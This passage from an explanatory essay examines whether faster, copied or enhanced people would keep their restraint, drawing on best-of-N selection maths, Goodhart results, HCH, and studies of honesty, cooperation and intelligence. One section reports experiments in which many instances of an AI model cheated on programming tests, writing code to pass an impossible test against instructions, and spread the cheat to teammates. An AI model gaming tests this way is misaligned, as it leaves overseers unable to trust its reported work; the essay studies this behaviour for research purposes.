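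Nobody has tested that on people over months or years. Nunes and colleagues varied how much reasoning five AI models could do before judging the same kind of cases. The change made no detectable difference for most of the models. Claude Sonnet 5 gave a rule's wording slightly less weight when it reasoned more, the reverse of what Flanagan and colleagues found in people. A language model is not an emulated person, so this is weak evidence about the manager. It shows only that longer reasoning need not increase the weight given to a rule's wording.

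The human results apply more directly to decisions she now makes in a hurry. At a thousand times human speed, four seconds last about 67 minutes. Suppose she is walking between two wards and passes a woman sitting quietly beside her father's bed after visiting hours, which exist so that patients can rest. Today she would probably smile and walk on. With an hour to think about it as she passes, she would be somewhat more likely to conclude that the woman was breaking the rule.

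## Many copies: what happens when one result is picked

A speed-up gives the hospital manager time to find plans she would otherwise never have reached. Copying doesn't require anyone to think for longer than usual. The ministry could ask 1,000 copies of her for one plan each, forecast the average wait under each plan, and adopt the one with the shortest forecast wait. Even if every copy were as restrained as she is today, the chosen plan might still involve turning patients away.

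### One lapse in a thousand

Suppose the manager offers an over-literal plan once in every 1,000 tries. Perhaps she is tired that day, or has talked herself into believing that the slow cases would do better elsewhere. If N copies plan independently, the chance that at least one of them offers such a plan is

1 − 0.999ᴺ

This comes to 63% for 1,000 copies and more than 99.99% for 10,000. Over-literal plans tend to have the best figures because concern for patients does not limit them. A selector who looks only at the figure will therefore usually pick an over-literal plan if there is one.

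Picking the plan with the best score causes more of the harm than the number of copies does, because it lets one copy's lapse decide the outcome. If the ministry instead drew one of the 1,000 plans at random, its chance of getting an over-literal one would still be 0.1%. If it let the copies vote on whether to turn patients away, nearly all of them would vote no.

The calculation also holds only if the copies differ. If the ministry started 1,000 copies from the same saved state and gave them identical briefings, they might all write the same plan, and 1,000 copies would be no more useful than one. To get different plans, the ministry would have to vary the briefings or wake the copies in different moods, which would also vary their lapses.

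An employer could select people in this way as well as plans. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky suggests that digital people might copy themselves hundreds of times to try different approaches to a problem, then keep the most successful version and make many copies of it. Any lapse that helped that version succeed would carry over to every copy. Shulman proposes saving an emulation regularly and choosing the state in which it is most productive, to avoid fatigue, distraction and boredom. But the manager probably also works fastest when no doubts about her patients slow her down, so this method could select the state in which she is least scrupulous.

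Selection can multiply the chance of any kind of plan by at most the number of copies. If the manager would offer a certain plan only once in a billion tries, 1,000 copies raise the chance to one in a million at most. If she would never offer it, no number of copies will produce it. Restraint that works 999 times in 1,000 is excellent in one manager but nearly useless in 10,000 competing copies, because it will fail in about ten of them and one of those plans may be picked.

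### How far the winner departs from ordinary behaviour

AI developers use the same procedure, called best-of-N sampling, on language models. The model writes N answers and a scoring program picks the one it rates highest. Researchers measure how far the result departs from the model's ordinary behaviour with a quantity called KL divergence. In the manager's case, it compares how likely each plan is to come out of the selection with how likely one copy is to offer it. The divergence is the natural logarithm of that ratio, averaged over the plans that selection produces, and its unit is the nat. The usual formula for best-of-N is

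divergence = ln N − (N − 1)/N

If we rank all plans by score from 0 to 1, an ordinary plan is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. Picking the highest-scoring of N plans multiplies the probability of a plan at rank u by N × uᴺ⁻¹. The logarithm of that factor is ln N + (N − 1) ln u. For the winning plan, ln u averages −1/N, so the logarithm averages ln N − (N − 1)/N.

For 1,000 copies the divergence is about 5.9 nats, so selection typically makes the winning plan several hundred times more likely than it would be from one copy. The divergence grows slowly. For a million copies it is only 12.8 nats.

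In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that the formula, which many researchers had assumed was exact, gives an upper bound on the divergence. The bound is close to exact when each possible result is so rare that the samples hardly ever repeat. If the manager had only two possible plans and was equally likely to offer either, the divergence could not exceed 0.69 nats, however many copies the ministry ran. Detailed hospital plans can differ in so many ways that the bound is probably close for them.

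The divergence does not distinguish good departures from bad ones. A timetable 5.9 nats from the manager's ordinary behaviour could be unusually good or unusually cruel.

### What a winning score is worth

The errors in the ministry's score determine which of these it gets. Suppose a plan's score is its true value to patients plus an independent error, and both follow normal (bell-shaped) curves with the same spread. The highest-scoring of 1,000 plans then scores about 4.6 standard deviations of true value above average. On average, half of that is real and half is error, so the plan's true value is about 2.3 standard deviations above average.

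The ministry gets a very good plan that is only half as good as it looks. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who has overestimated what the item is worth. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the only harm is that the plan is worse than expected, and more copies keep producing better plans. A million copies would raise the chosen plan's true value to about 3.4 standard deviations above average.

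The gain can disappear if some errors are enormous. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider a selector who keeps only options that score above some bar, and then raises the bar. Picking the best of more and more plans has a similar effect. They prove that, as the bar rises, the average true value of the surviving options falls back to that of an ordinary option if the following conditions hold:

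- The error is independent of the true value, and the true value has a finite average.
- The error is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed. Roughly, when two such errors add up to something huge, one of them is almost always huge by itself.
- Extreme true values are much rarer than extreme errors. For some power p greater than 1, tᵖ times the chance that the true value exceeds t becomes negligible, as t grows, beside the chance that the error exceeds t.

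A very high score could come from a brilliant plan or from a huge mistake in the forecast. If mistakes that large are far more common than plans that good, a very high score almost always comes from a mistake, and the plan behind it is no better than average.

Kwa and colleagues also prove an opposite result for errors whose extremes are rare enough, as on a normal curve. If such errors are independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, raising the minimum score improves the surviving options without limit. The result can fail if the errors depend on true value. Suppose the forecasts are exact for very good and very bad plans but vary widely for middling ones. Almost all the highest scores will then go to middling plans, even though every error follows a normal curve.

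Errors in the waiting figure are unlikely to be so predictable. A forecast for a plan that doesn't manipulate the figure might be wrong by a week or two. But if a plan removes sick people from the list, the figure no longer reflects their health, so the score can overstate the plan's benefit by any amount.

Suppose honest plans have normally distributed errors, as before, but one plan in 1,000 is over-literal, scores higher than every honest plan, and leaves patients three standard deviations worse off than an ordinary plan would.

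| Copies | Chance that the winner is over-literal | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1% | +1.0 |
| 100 | 10% | +1.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −1.1 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% | −3.0 |

The ministry would do best with about 60 copies. If it tried ten, then 50, and saw patients benefit each time, it would have good reason to try 1,000.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that experiments with language models have found the same rise and fall. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, as selection gets stronger the true value either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. They recommend finding the turning point and stopping there, or choosing among the high scorers partly by chance. Their method for finding the turning point needs a sample of cases in which someone knows both the true value and the score. For a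 hospital, that would mean following patients for years. Combining several scores reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, according to *From Curiosity to Caution*.

It is uncertain how often real scores have errors bad enough to wipe out the gain. Kwa and colleagues examined two programs that score language models' answers and found no clear sign of heavy tails, but they warn that heavy-tailed quantities are common elsewhere.

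### Humans consulting copies of themselves

The ministry could instead have the copies help one another. Paul Christiano proposed an idealised arrangement of this kind in 2016 to define what a person would conclude with unlimited help. In it, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers questions exactly as he would if he had the machine too. In effect, Hugh consults a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". He considered it his best precise definition of a person's enlightened judgement, but one with plenty of problems.

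In one version, each copy spends up to two weeks on a question, can ask fresh copies smaller questions, and then returns an answer. If the manager asks ten questions and each copy below her does the same, the fifth level down has 100,000 copies. No copy works long enough for its values to drift far, and none is competing to produce the best figure. The hope is that if every step is something a decent, careful person would do, the whole process will be decent too.

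One objection is that selection can return through the messages copies pass up the tree. Suppose a few copies at the bottom ignore their questions and send up an alarming argument they think the manager urgently needs to hear. Each copy above reads ten answers and tends to pass on the most striking. After five rounds, the manager may be reading the most striking of 100,000 messages, which is best-of-N selection with persuasiveness as the score. This can happen even if every copy is honest, and the argument that reaches the manager may be false.

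Dividing the work can also deprive each copy of the information that interpretive restraint depends on. One copy might be asked which operations take up the most theatre time, and another how to fill a theatre with short operations. Both can answer honestly without learning that the manager will combine their answers into a plan to postpone the difficult patients. Any one copy would have recognised the plan as wrong if she had worked it all out herself. The copies could attach the full background to every question, but reading it takes time, and they have only two weeks.

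Defenders of the idea can point out that shared values prevent many of the problems in real organisations. Economists usually explain waste in large firms by conflicts of interest, such as employees claiming credit for other people's work, and copies of one person should have fewer of these conflicts. Critics reply that even small organisations whose members share the same aims have trouble coordinating, because people find it hard to divide up a new problem and to know what to tell each other. This seems right, and it would apply to the manager's copies, who could misunderstand one another even though they wanted the same thing.

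A more general defence is that if a tree of copies would reach a bad conclusion, the same person thinking alone for just as long might too. But a person who goes to bed with a half-finished thought wakes up with nearly all of it, including doubts she never put into words, which a copy would not get from reading a page of conclusions. Every copy also starts with the same habits of mind, so the same mistake in framing the problem can recur at every level of the tree. Christiano himself saw a tension between safety and ability, since a more guarded Hugh would be more likely to preserve his own judgement but would get less done.

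### Loyalty to a lineage

Copies might also work together because they feel loyal to one another. Shulman argues that competition would favour groups of related, self-sacrificing copies, partly because their members could keep agreements with one another without relying on courts.

The same loyalty removes a restraint the manager has now, that other people may refuse to help her. Suppose a plan needs the cooperation of five people, and each has a 50% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the plan goes ahead about 3% of the time. If all five are copies of one person who think alike, it goes ahead 50% of the time. A good manager's copies would all refuse a cruel plan, so copying can make a hospital more reliable as well as more dangerous. But the outcome then depends on one woman's character instead of on several people who were unlikely to fail in the same way.

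Shulman wrote that copies of one saved state could staff an entire army, civil service and police force, with perhaps one copy to watch each resident. He thought such a force could protect a liberal constitution or create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". To restore some independence, he proposed that rival states form inspection teams with members from each side's lineage. Any member could warn the outside world if the others broke the agreement.

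Hanson, replying on Overcoming Bias, doubts that lineages would grow so large or so united. He observes that organisms and small teams are much more united in their values than nations are, and argues that even agents with identical values can coordinate poorly. Contracts, property rights and trade can achieve most of the gains Shulman describes, and copies would need property rights anyway to protect them from theft by other people's copies. Hanson does expect copies of one person to fill whole lines of work, and thinks this will make it a little easier for them to coordinate. If he is right, rival firms and courts would still check one another, but a patient might deal with a manager, a booking clerk and a complaints officer who were all copies of the same woman.

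### What people do in groups

The manager's copies would also behave as members of a group, and people in groups sometimes do what few of them would do alone. In *I Lie? We Lie! Why?* (2018), the economists Kocher, Schudy and Spantig paid people according to the die roll they reported. Participants lied more often when they reported as members of a group. Talking to one another accounted for most of the increase, and lying increased whether or not the members' pay depended on one another's reports. Copies might be especially vulnerable to this, since an excuse that convinces one will probably convince the rest.

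Groups can also fail because each member expects the others to act. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Darley and Latané had students talk over an intercom until one speaker seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who believed nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. The share fell to 62% when they thought one other person was listening, and to 31% when they thought four others were.

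A later meta-analysis, published by Fischer and colleagues in 2011, found that people are less likely to help, on average, when others are present, though this effect is weaker in dangerous emergencies. Philpot and colleagues studied security-camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in three countries. Somebody intervened in about nine out of ten, and intervention was more likely when more bystanders were present.

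The two kinds of result are compatible, because a larger group also has more people who might act. If five bystanders each had a 31% chance of helping and decided independently, the chance that at least one would help would be 84%, almost the same as for a person alone. Likewise, if each of 1,000 copies of the manager independently had only a 1% chance of objecting to a cruel plan, at least one almost certainly would. This helps patients only if the ministry has decided that one objection can stop a plan. Otherwise, under best-of-N selection, a plan proposed by a single copy can still win.

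### Cheating among copies of an AI model

Researchers cannot run these experiments on copied people, but they can run them on thousands of instances of one AI model. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 such experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them instances of a single model. Each agent had to write a program that would pass a set of tests, but one test was wrong, so no honest program could pass them all. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to satisfy a test and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

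When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those whose record showed only honest work. The model was the same in each case. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

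The rule for accepting work mattered even when agents had no bad example to follow. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which told agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. A ministry that told every copy it would adopt the plan with the lowest waiting figure would be sending much the same message, and might get over-literal plans more often than one time in 1,000.

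These results are only indirect evidence about people. The agents may have copied a cheat because it showed them how to pass, with little regard for what the group approved of, and every task was a programming problem with an impossible test. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it saw an accepted cheat. Still, the results show that testing one copy alone can badly underestimate what a thousand copies will do together.

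Some findings support the remedies that copying makes possible. Of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figure was 39%. Replacing working copies with fresh ones, as Shulman suggests, might therefore stop some bad habits from spreading. Warnings also helped. In the networks, cheating reached 30% after three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent and 12% when they posted warnings. But once the system had accepted a cheat, most agents who saw it cheated even after a warning.

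### Whether copies can check one another

The ministry could ask some of its 1,000 conscientious managers to review the others' plans. Suppose each reviewer catches nine over-literal plans in ten and misses the tenth only through inattention. Three reviewers working separately would all miss the same plan only one time in 1,000. The chance that any over-literal plan from 1,000 copies gets through would then fall from 63% to about 0.1%.

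Like the saved manager who checks the working one, a fresh copy would not have talked herself into the plan she was reviewing. Encouragingly, in one of Vaid's experiments, a reviewer running the same model as the agents it checked approved only one of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated, even though it was nearly always marked as rejected. The ministry would be wise to keep rejected plans away from copies who are still writing their own.

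Review works less well against mistakes that all the copies share. Suppose a copy proposes to write to everyone on the waiting list and remove those who do not reply within ten days. This seems reasonable to the manager, since some people on any list have moved away or recovered. She and all her copies have always read and answered their post promptly, so they may not think of patients who cannot read the letter. A clerk who had spent years on the telephone with such patients would see at once that they would lose their places.

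If one over-literal plan in 20 falls into a gap of this kind, more reviewers from the same lineage will not catch it. With 1,000 copies writing plans, the chance that at least one such plan gets past every reviewer is about 5%. With 10,000 it is 39%, and with 100,000 it is over 99%. Such a plan will also tend to win, because the reviewers have removed most of its over-literal competitors. Selection then favours plans that exploit the reviewers' blind spots as well as flaws in the score, and the more plans the ministry collects, the more likely it is to find one with a fault that the manager's conscience misses.

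Reviewers from other lineages would help, and so would people like the clerk, as long as their blind spots differ from the manager's. A human cannot read 100,000 plans, but she can read the winner in an afternoon. Her refusal has to count, though. If she rejects the winning plan and the ministry keeps offering her the next best one until she approves, it will be searching for her blind spots too.

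## Smarter people: whether intelligence weakens or strengthens restraint

A faster manager, or a thousand copies of her, would still reason only as well as the original. Enhancement would make her reason better, which could strengthen or weaken her restraint. She might see more clearly what the ministry wanted and which patients a plan would hurt. But she might get better at arguing herself out of her scruples, and perhaps nobody around her would be clever enough to spot the flaw.

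### How values come apart at the extremes

The manager believes that patients should live longer, suffer less and make their own decisions. She has never needed to work out how these beliefs fit together, because most of what a hospital can do to serve one also serves the others. If she were much cleverer, she would probably notice conflicts between them and look for a single principle underneath. If she settled on reducing suffering and had the power to pursue it without limit, she might keep the whole population sedated. With the same power, she might instead pursue longer life and keep people alive for decades after they had begged to die. She could defend either policy with a belief she already holds.

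Scott Alexander argues in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (Slate Star Codex, 2018) that moral theories agree on familiar cases but diverge in extreme ones. People test every theory against the same familiar cases, so utilitarians, religious believers and followers of strict moral rules all approve of giving to charity and disapprove of stealing from the poor. Taken to extremes, he suggests, utilitarianism would fill the universe with rats on heroin, while religious morality would have everyone singing praise inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. He compares the theories to San Francisco Bay Area train lines that share a route between Balboa Park and West Oakland but then separate, with one ending in Richmond and another in Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

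Two people can therefore disagree without knowing it. Alexander imagines people whose ideas of happiness differ slightly but who answer 99.9% of questions about it the same way. Likewise, the ministry and the manager could agree about every case either had met, and no interview about those cases would show where they would disagree once she was enhanced.

Alexander's title refers to a milder pattern. The person with the strongest arms rarely has the strongest grip, though the two kinds of strength usually go together. He doubts that this fits the moral case, and a simple calculation supports his doubt. Suppose two theories score a million possible policies, and the scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9. The first theory's top policy scores about 4.9 standard deviations above average on that theory and about 4.4 on the other, so followers of the second theory would like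 it nearly as much. The theories can end up at opposite extremes only if they stop agreeing about policies that nobody has tried. Greater intelligence makes this more dangerous because it brings untried policies within reach.

Alexander finds both destinations repugnant because he wants a morality that follows all the lines at once. One reader concluded that people should stay where most moral systems agree. Another called this a very good rule for anyone who lacks the power to carry out extreme choices, as everyone now alive does, but a problem for a being who could remake the world.

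An enhanced manager could follow the rule better than most people, because she could work out where the theories start to disagree. Whether she would want to depends on how she treats her own repugnance. If she takes it as evidence that a plan is wrong, it will stop her. But someone who has reasoned her way to a theory can dismiss such feelings as prejudice, and a better reasoner will find that easier. Alexander adds that the difficulty troubles people like him, who think morality depends on what humans mean by it. If moral truth exists independently of anyone's opinion, better reasoning might lead her to it.

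### Why the argument would spare humans

Yudkowsky has long argued that human value is fragile, meaning that a future missing a single ingredient of it could be worthless. For example, people who never got bored might replay one perfect experience forever. On this view, a very powerful AI with slightly wrong values would create a world with almost nothing good in it. Writers on AI risk call such an AI a "paperclipper", after an imaginary machine that turns everything into paperclips. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith (2024) asks why the same argument would not apply to human beings.

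Some of Carlsmith's friends see nothing wrong with repeating the best possible experience, or with living in a pleasant illusion. If value is so fragile, these friends are paperclippers by Yudkowsky's standards. People share genes, bodies and ways of thinking, but Carlsmith points out that nobody has shown this is enough to make their values agree. Classical utilitarians and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, have even more in common, including the blogs they read. Yet at the extreme, classical utilitarians want a universe full of bliss and negative utilitarians want an empty one. Many people also want good things mainly for themselves and their families, which puts them in conflict even when they don't disagree about philosophy.

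Carlsmith finds the same problem in predictions about how AI values will form. Nate Soares, of the research institute that Yudkowsky founded, expects the first artificial minds to be a tangle whose eventual goals depend on how they happen to resolve their own contradictions. Carlsmith thinks human minds are similar. Yudkowsky adds that the world corrects false beliefs but does not correct values in the same way. For the enhanced manager, this means better reasoning should steadily improve her forecasts of waiting times, because she can check them against whether patients turn up. She will get no comparable evidence that she has adopted a bad moral theory.

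Taken to its conclusion, the argument implies that people should distrust even their own future selves, since reading a book or falling in love might change their values slightly. Carlsmith calls this a deeper atheism because, on this view, one can trust nobody with great power except oneself at this moment. He presents the view as where some common assumptions lead, but he thinks many of them are questionable. Neither he nor Yudkowsky holds the view.

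Carlsmith has since added, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, that he has yet to see anyone work out the case for fragile value rigorously. If that case makes implausible predictions about humans, he thinks people should ask what is different about AIs. One answer is that AIs differ from humans far more than humans differ from one another.

Some values avoid the problem altogether, such as Carlsmith's example of "nice" values, which include some concern for how things go by other people's standards. A manager with such values doesn't need to share her patients' ideals exactly, as long as she keeps caring whether they get what they themselves would want. That concern is much of what interpretive restraint consists of. But Carlsmith worries that niceness might itself have to be exactly right if someone pursued it hard enough.

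In the earlier essay, he says that a great many humans would do far better than paperclips if they had total power. He also thinks that much of the danger comes from imagining a single agent who takes over everything. Shared norms help people live together, but so do checks and balances, which give everyone "a heavy dose of not having to find out" what others would do as dictators. A commenter objects that if every powerful newcomer with different values made life worse for those already here, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone alive, which seems wrong. This is a good reply when the newcomers are roughly equal in ability and depend on one another, but it is much less reassuring about one manager who can outthink everybody else.

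### Cooperation between people of different ability

Existing differences in intelligence provide some evidence of how better reasoning affects conduct. In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) gave students at the University of Warwick a test of pattern puzzles and later grouped them by score, without telling them how they had been grouped. In total, 792 people took part across several games and ways of sorting. In the main game, two players each earned 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 50 and the other earned 12. After each round, the same pair had a 75% chance of playing again.

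Both groups cooperated at about the same rate at first. The rate then rose to between 80% and 90% among the high scorers but stayed at about 40% among the low scorers. The low scorers more often defected just after both players had cooperated, which gained them two extra points but reduced what they earned in later rounds. Proto and colleagues attribute this partly to people losing track of a strategy they had meant to follow.

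High scorers apparently understood better when cooperation was worthwhile, but they do not seem to have been kinder. The two groups were about equally likely to say that they cooperated because it was right. When the researchers cut the chance of another round to 50%, high scorers also cooperated at low rates in most sessions, probably because there was much less to gain from trusting a stranger. At 75%, cooperating throughout earns an average of 192 points, compared with 125 for betraying a partner who then never cooperates again. At 50%, the averages are 96 and 75.

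That is a weak basis for restraint in someone who no longer needs partners. When the researchers put people of mixed ability together, the high scorers did not exploit the others, and everyone's cooperation tended to rise. But the players did not know one another's scores. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023) studied 430 people in Heidelberg and Frankfurt, some of whom saw roughly how their partners had scored. One hundred of them played the same game as the Warwick students. Those who could see that they had the higher score were about 12.5 percentage points less likely to open by cooperating, and the effect grew with the gap in ability. Their lower-scoring partners earned about 2.3 points less in opening rounds than similar players whose partners did not know the scores.

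In another game, the two players earned nothing unless they settled on the same outcome, but each preferred a different one. Players who knew they were the cleverer of the pair pushed for their own favourite about six percentage points more often. Their pairs failed to agree more often as a result, so they didn't get their favourite any more often. When the researchers made the outcomes more unequal, the cleverer players tended to concede.

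Lambrecht and colleagues suggest that high scorers distrusted their partners' grasp of the game, which is different from wanting to take advantage of them. The enhanced manager might feel the same about the ministry's officials. Knowing she was cleverer than all those she dealt with, she might stop consulting them because she expected them to get things wrong.

### Honesty, excuses and loopholes

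There is mildly encouraging evidence that smarter people lie less when a lie would benefit them. IZA's *Are you clever enough to tell the truth* describes an experiment by Bradley Ruffle and Yossi Tobol, who asked 427 Israeli soldiers to roll a die in private and report the number. Higher numbers earned more time off. Soldiers as a group reported too many high numbers, but those with better scores on the army's entrance test exaggerated less. The researchers also found over-reporting among 156 people in a shopping mall who could earn small sums. They suggest that cleverer people think through the consequences of lying, such as being found out later or thinking less of themselves. A manager whom nobody could catch would still have the loss of self-respect to consider, but not the risk of being found out.

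The effect may disappear when the lie serves a good cause. *Understanding the Link between Intelligence and Lying* (2021) found that people with high scores on a similar puzzle test reported their die rolls honestly when they would keep the money, but showed no aversion to lying when it went to charity. This does not make them unscrupulous, since few people would think badly of someone who cheated an experimenter to help a charity. But the enhanced manager would mostly be tempted to do wrong for a good cause, for example by abandoning a hundred patients to cure a thousand.

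Ability also makes lying easier. Köbis and colleagues (2019) report that people tend to lie less for their own profit when a demanding memory task distracts them, which suggests that lying takes mental effort. An enhanced person would have more mental capacity for it. Students who cheat also tend to be more impulsive and more likely to find bad behaviour understandable, according to *Personality, attitude, and demographic correlates of academic dishonesty* (2020). Enhancement might make the manager less impulsive but better at justifying bad behaviour.

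Psychologists have tested whether clever people are better at justifying what they want to believe. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* illustrates the usual task with invented figures. Crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while in cities without gun control it rose in 107 and fell in 21. These figures favour gun control, because crime rose in 75% of the cities with it and 84% of those without. But someone who only compares 223 with 107 will conclude that gun control increases crime.

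Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, gave about 1,100 American adults problems of this kind. People who were good with numbers did better than others when the figures were supposedly about a skin cream. When the same figures were supposedly about gun control, Democrats and Republicans tended to reach the answers that suited them, and the division was widest among the most numerate. The researchers concluded that people use their reasoning selectively to defend their own side's views.

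Later work has mostly failed to confirm this. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* notes that *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) did not find the pattern, and *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists several other failures to find it. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) tested a large representative sample of Americans on five disputed issues. People read the figures more accurately when the answer suited their politics, but numerate people were more accurate either way. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, more numerate people were also better at telling two invented studies apart, but the evidence on whether they were less biased towards their own side was inconclusive.

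On balance, being good with numbers seems to help people see unwelcome facts, so it should help the manager notice when a plan harms patients. But every table in these experiments had a right answer, and she can't use a table to work out whether a good result excuses a bad act.

Surveys of what people value give mixed results. Zakharin and Bates (2025), in *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults*, questioned 1,320 people in two studies about broad moral concerns such as care, loyalty and purity. Cleverer people endorsed all of these less strongly, as PsyPost's *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* reports. Yet Hedrih (2024), in *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds*, describes a survey of more than 15,000 Australians in which cleverer people put more weight on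 kindness and concern for everyone, and less on tradition and conformity. Both results could be right if intelligent people tend to trust inherited moral feelings less but still care about others. A manager who changed in that way would want good results as much as ever, but would have fewer feelings to stop her from doing something bad to get them. However, questionnaire answers are poor evidence of how people would behave.

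Research on loopholes comes closest to studying the over-literal pursuit of a goal. A child whose parent says "put the tablet down" may lay it on the table and keep playing. In *Learning Loopholes* (2025), Sophie Bridgers and colleagues report that children start doing this at around five or six. They expect less trouble for using a loophole than for openly disobeying, and they get better at inventing loopholes between five and ten. In related work with adults, Bridgers and colleagues found that people mostly use loopholes with equals and superiors. Adults expect others to use them when the two sides want different things and openly refusing would have bad consequences.

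Using a loophole deliberately requires understanding what the speaker meant, so the same ability allows both interpretive restraint and the evasion of instructions. Greater intelligence would help the manager find more loopholes, just as it would help her find more ways around any fixed prohibition. The research suggests she would want to use them mainly if her aims conflicted with the ministry's. If she became powerful enough to refuse openly, she might not use loopholes at all.

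### How far these comparisons reach

All these studies compare people within the normal range, and several used only students. About one person in 740 scores more than three standard deviations above the average on an intelligence test, and about one in a billion would score more than six above it. That would be about eight people in the world, too few for an experiment like the one at Warwick, and nobody has data on minds beyond that.

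In the cooperation experiments, high scorers cooperated more than low scorers when they played with their equals, but less when they knew that a partner was less able. If a gap in ability can reverse the effect among university students, we can infer little from a small positive link between intelligence and good conduct about how someone far cleverer than everyone else would behave.

Another weakness is that most of the studies compare different people at one point in time. The smarter soldiers may also have had better schools, more stable homes and more to lose. Enhancement would change a person's ability after her upbringing, and none of this research shows what effect that would have.

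### Better reasoning without better motives

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think it would be dangerous to make people smarter without also improving their motives. In *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008), they argue that it is easier to do harm than good, since one person can kill many others far more quickly than anyone could save as many. As knowledge advances, more people can make weapons that could kill huge numbers of people. If ten million people could make such weapons and only one in a million wanted to use them, ten people would still have to be stopped. Persson and Savulescu therefore want research into drugs or genetic changes that would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice.

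This argument is about the few people who start with bad motives, so it gives no reason to think the manager would lose her scruples. It does suggest that a society could become more dangerous even if nobody's character changed.

John Harris replies in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) that reasoning itself helps people act morally. Many prejudices rest on false beliefs, which education and clear thinking can correct, and people with stronger sympathy would still have to work out whom to help and how. He also fears that some methods of moral enhancement would take away people's freedom to do wrong, and he thinks there is no virtue in doing right without that freedom. Persson and Savulescu answer that naturally kind people are no less free than others, so becoming kinder need not make anyone less free.

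Harris is probably right that good intentions need good reasoning. An enhanced manager would meet cases that her old matron never imagined, such as whether pausing an emulated patient counts as abandoning him. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith similarly describes philosophy as central to how people extend their concepts to new situations. But people can only use reasoning to serve motives they already have. Harold Shipman was intelligent enough to qualify as a doctor, and he presumably knew that murdering his patients was wrong.

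The question has become more practical because some people now propose enhancing humans as a way to cope with AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares call for a halt to developing superintelligence and favour making some humans smarter so that they might eventually work out how to build it safely. They hope for people clever enough to recognise when their own plans will not work. This kind of restraint would be valuable, but it guards against mistakes more than against bad motives.

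Their proposal also depends on enhanced people keeping values that others can live with. If slight differences in values ruin everything under extreme optimization, as Yudkowsky has argued about AIs, Carlsmith's question applies to these people too. A defender can reply that enhanced people would be only somewhat smarter than the smartest people alive today, and that none of them would control the world. Both limits would keep them closer to the familiar cases in which human values agree.

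Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who promotes research into genetic methods of raising intelligence, recognises, among other dangers, that some enhanced people might use their ability to build powerful AI sooner. Genetic methods would at least work slowly, because the enhanced people would start as babies. They would grow up among parents, teachers and friends who could correct them, and some of the friends might be as clever as they were. If they turned out less scrupulous than their parents, other people would have years to notice before any of them held much power.

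## Power without accountability: what the human record shows

Nobody has yet sped up, copied or enhanced a person, but people do gain power over others while keeping the same brains. A hospital manager who becomes health minister has the same drives and habits of reasoning she had the week before. That makes powerful people the nearest real equivalent to the thought experiments. In the most useful cases, nobody can object to what the powerful person does, so fear of being caught can no longer explain any restraint that remains.

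### Giving money when nobody can know

Economists study a small version of this situation with the dictator game. One player, the dictator, receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. A purely selfish dictator would give nothing, but most people give something. Flage (2025), in *Taking games*, pooled 39 experiments and found that dictators left the other player about 27.5% of the money on average.

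In most of these experiments the two players never learn each other's identity, but the experimenter can see what everyone chose. Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991), in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, suspected that dictators gave money to avoid looking greedy to the experimenter, or because they hoped to be invited back, so they designed a version in which nobody could find out what each dictator gave. Each dictator took a plain envelope to the back of the room and opened it inside a large cardboard box. Most envelopes held ten one-dollar bills and ten slips of blank paper, and the dictator kept any ten items, so every returned envelope felt equally thick. A few envelopes held no money to begin with, so a stranger who received only paper could not be sure that a dictator had kept all the money.

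Two-thirds of the 36 dictators in the game gave nothing, and 84% gave a dollar or less. Two split the money equally, and one gave away nine dollars. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that generosity in such games comes mainly from what people expect others to think or do, and hardly at all from a private preference for fairness.

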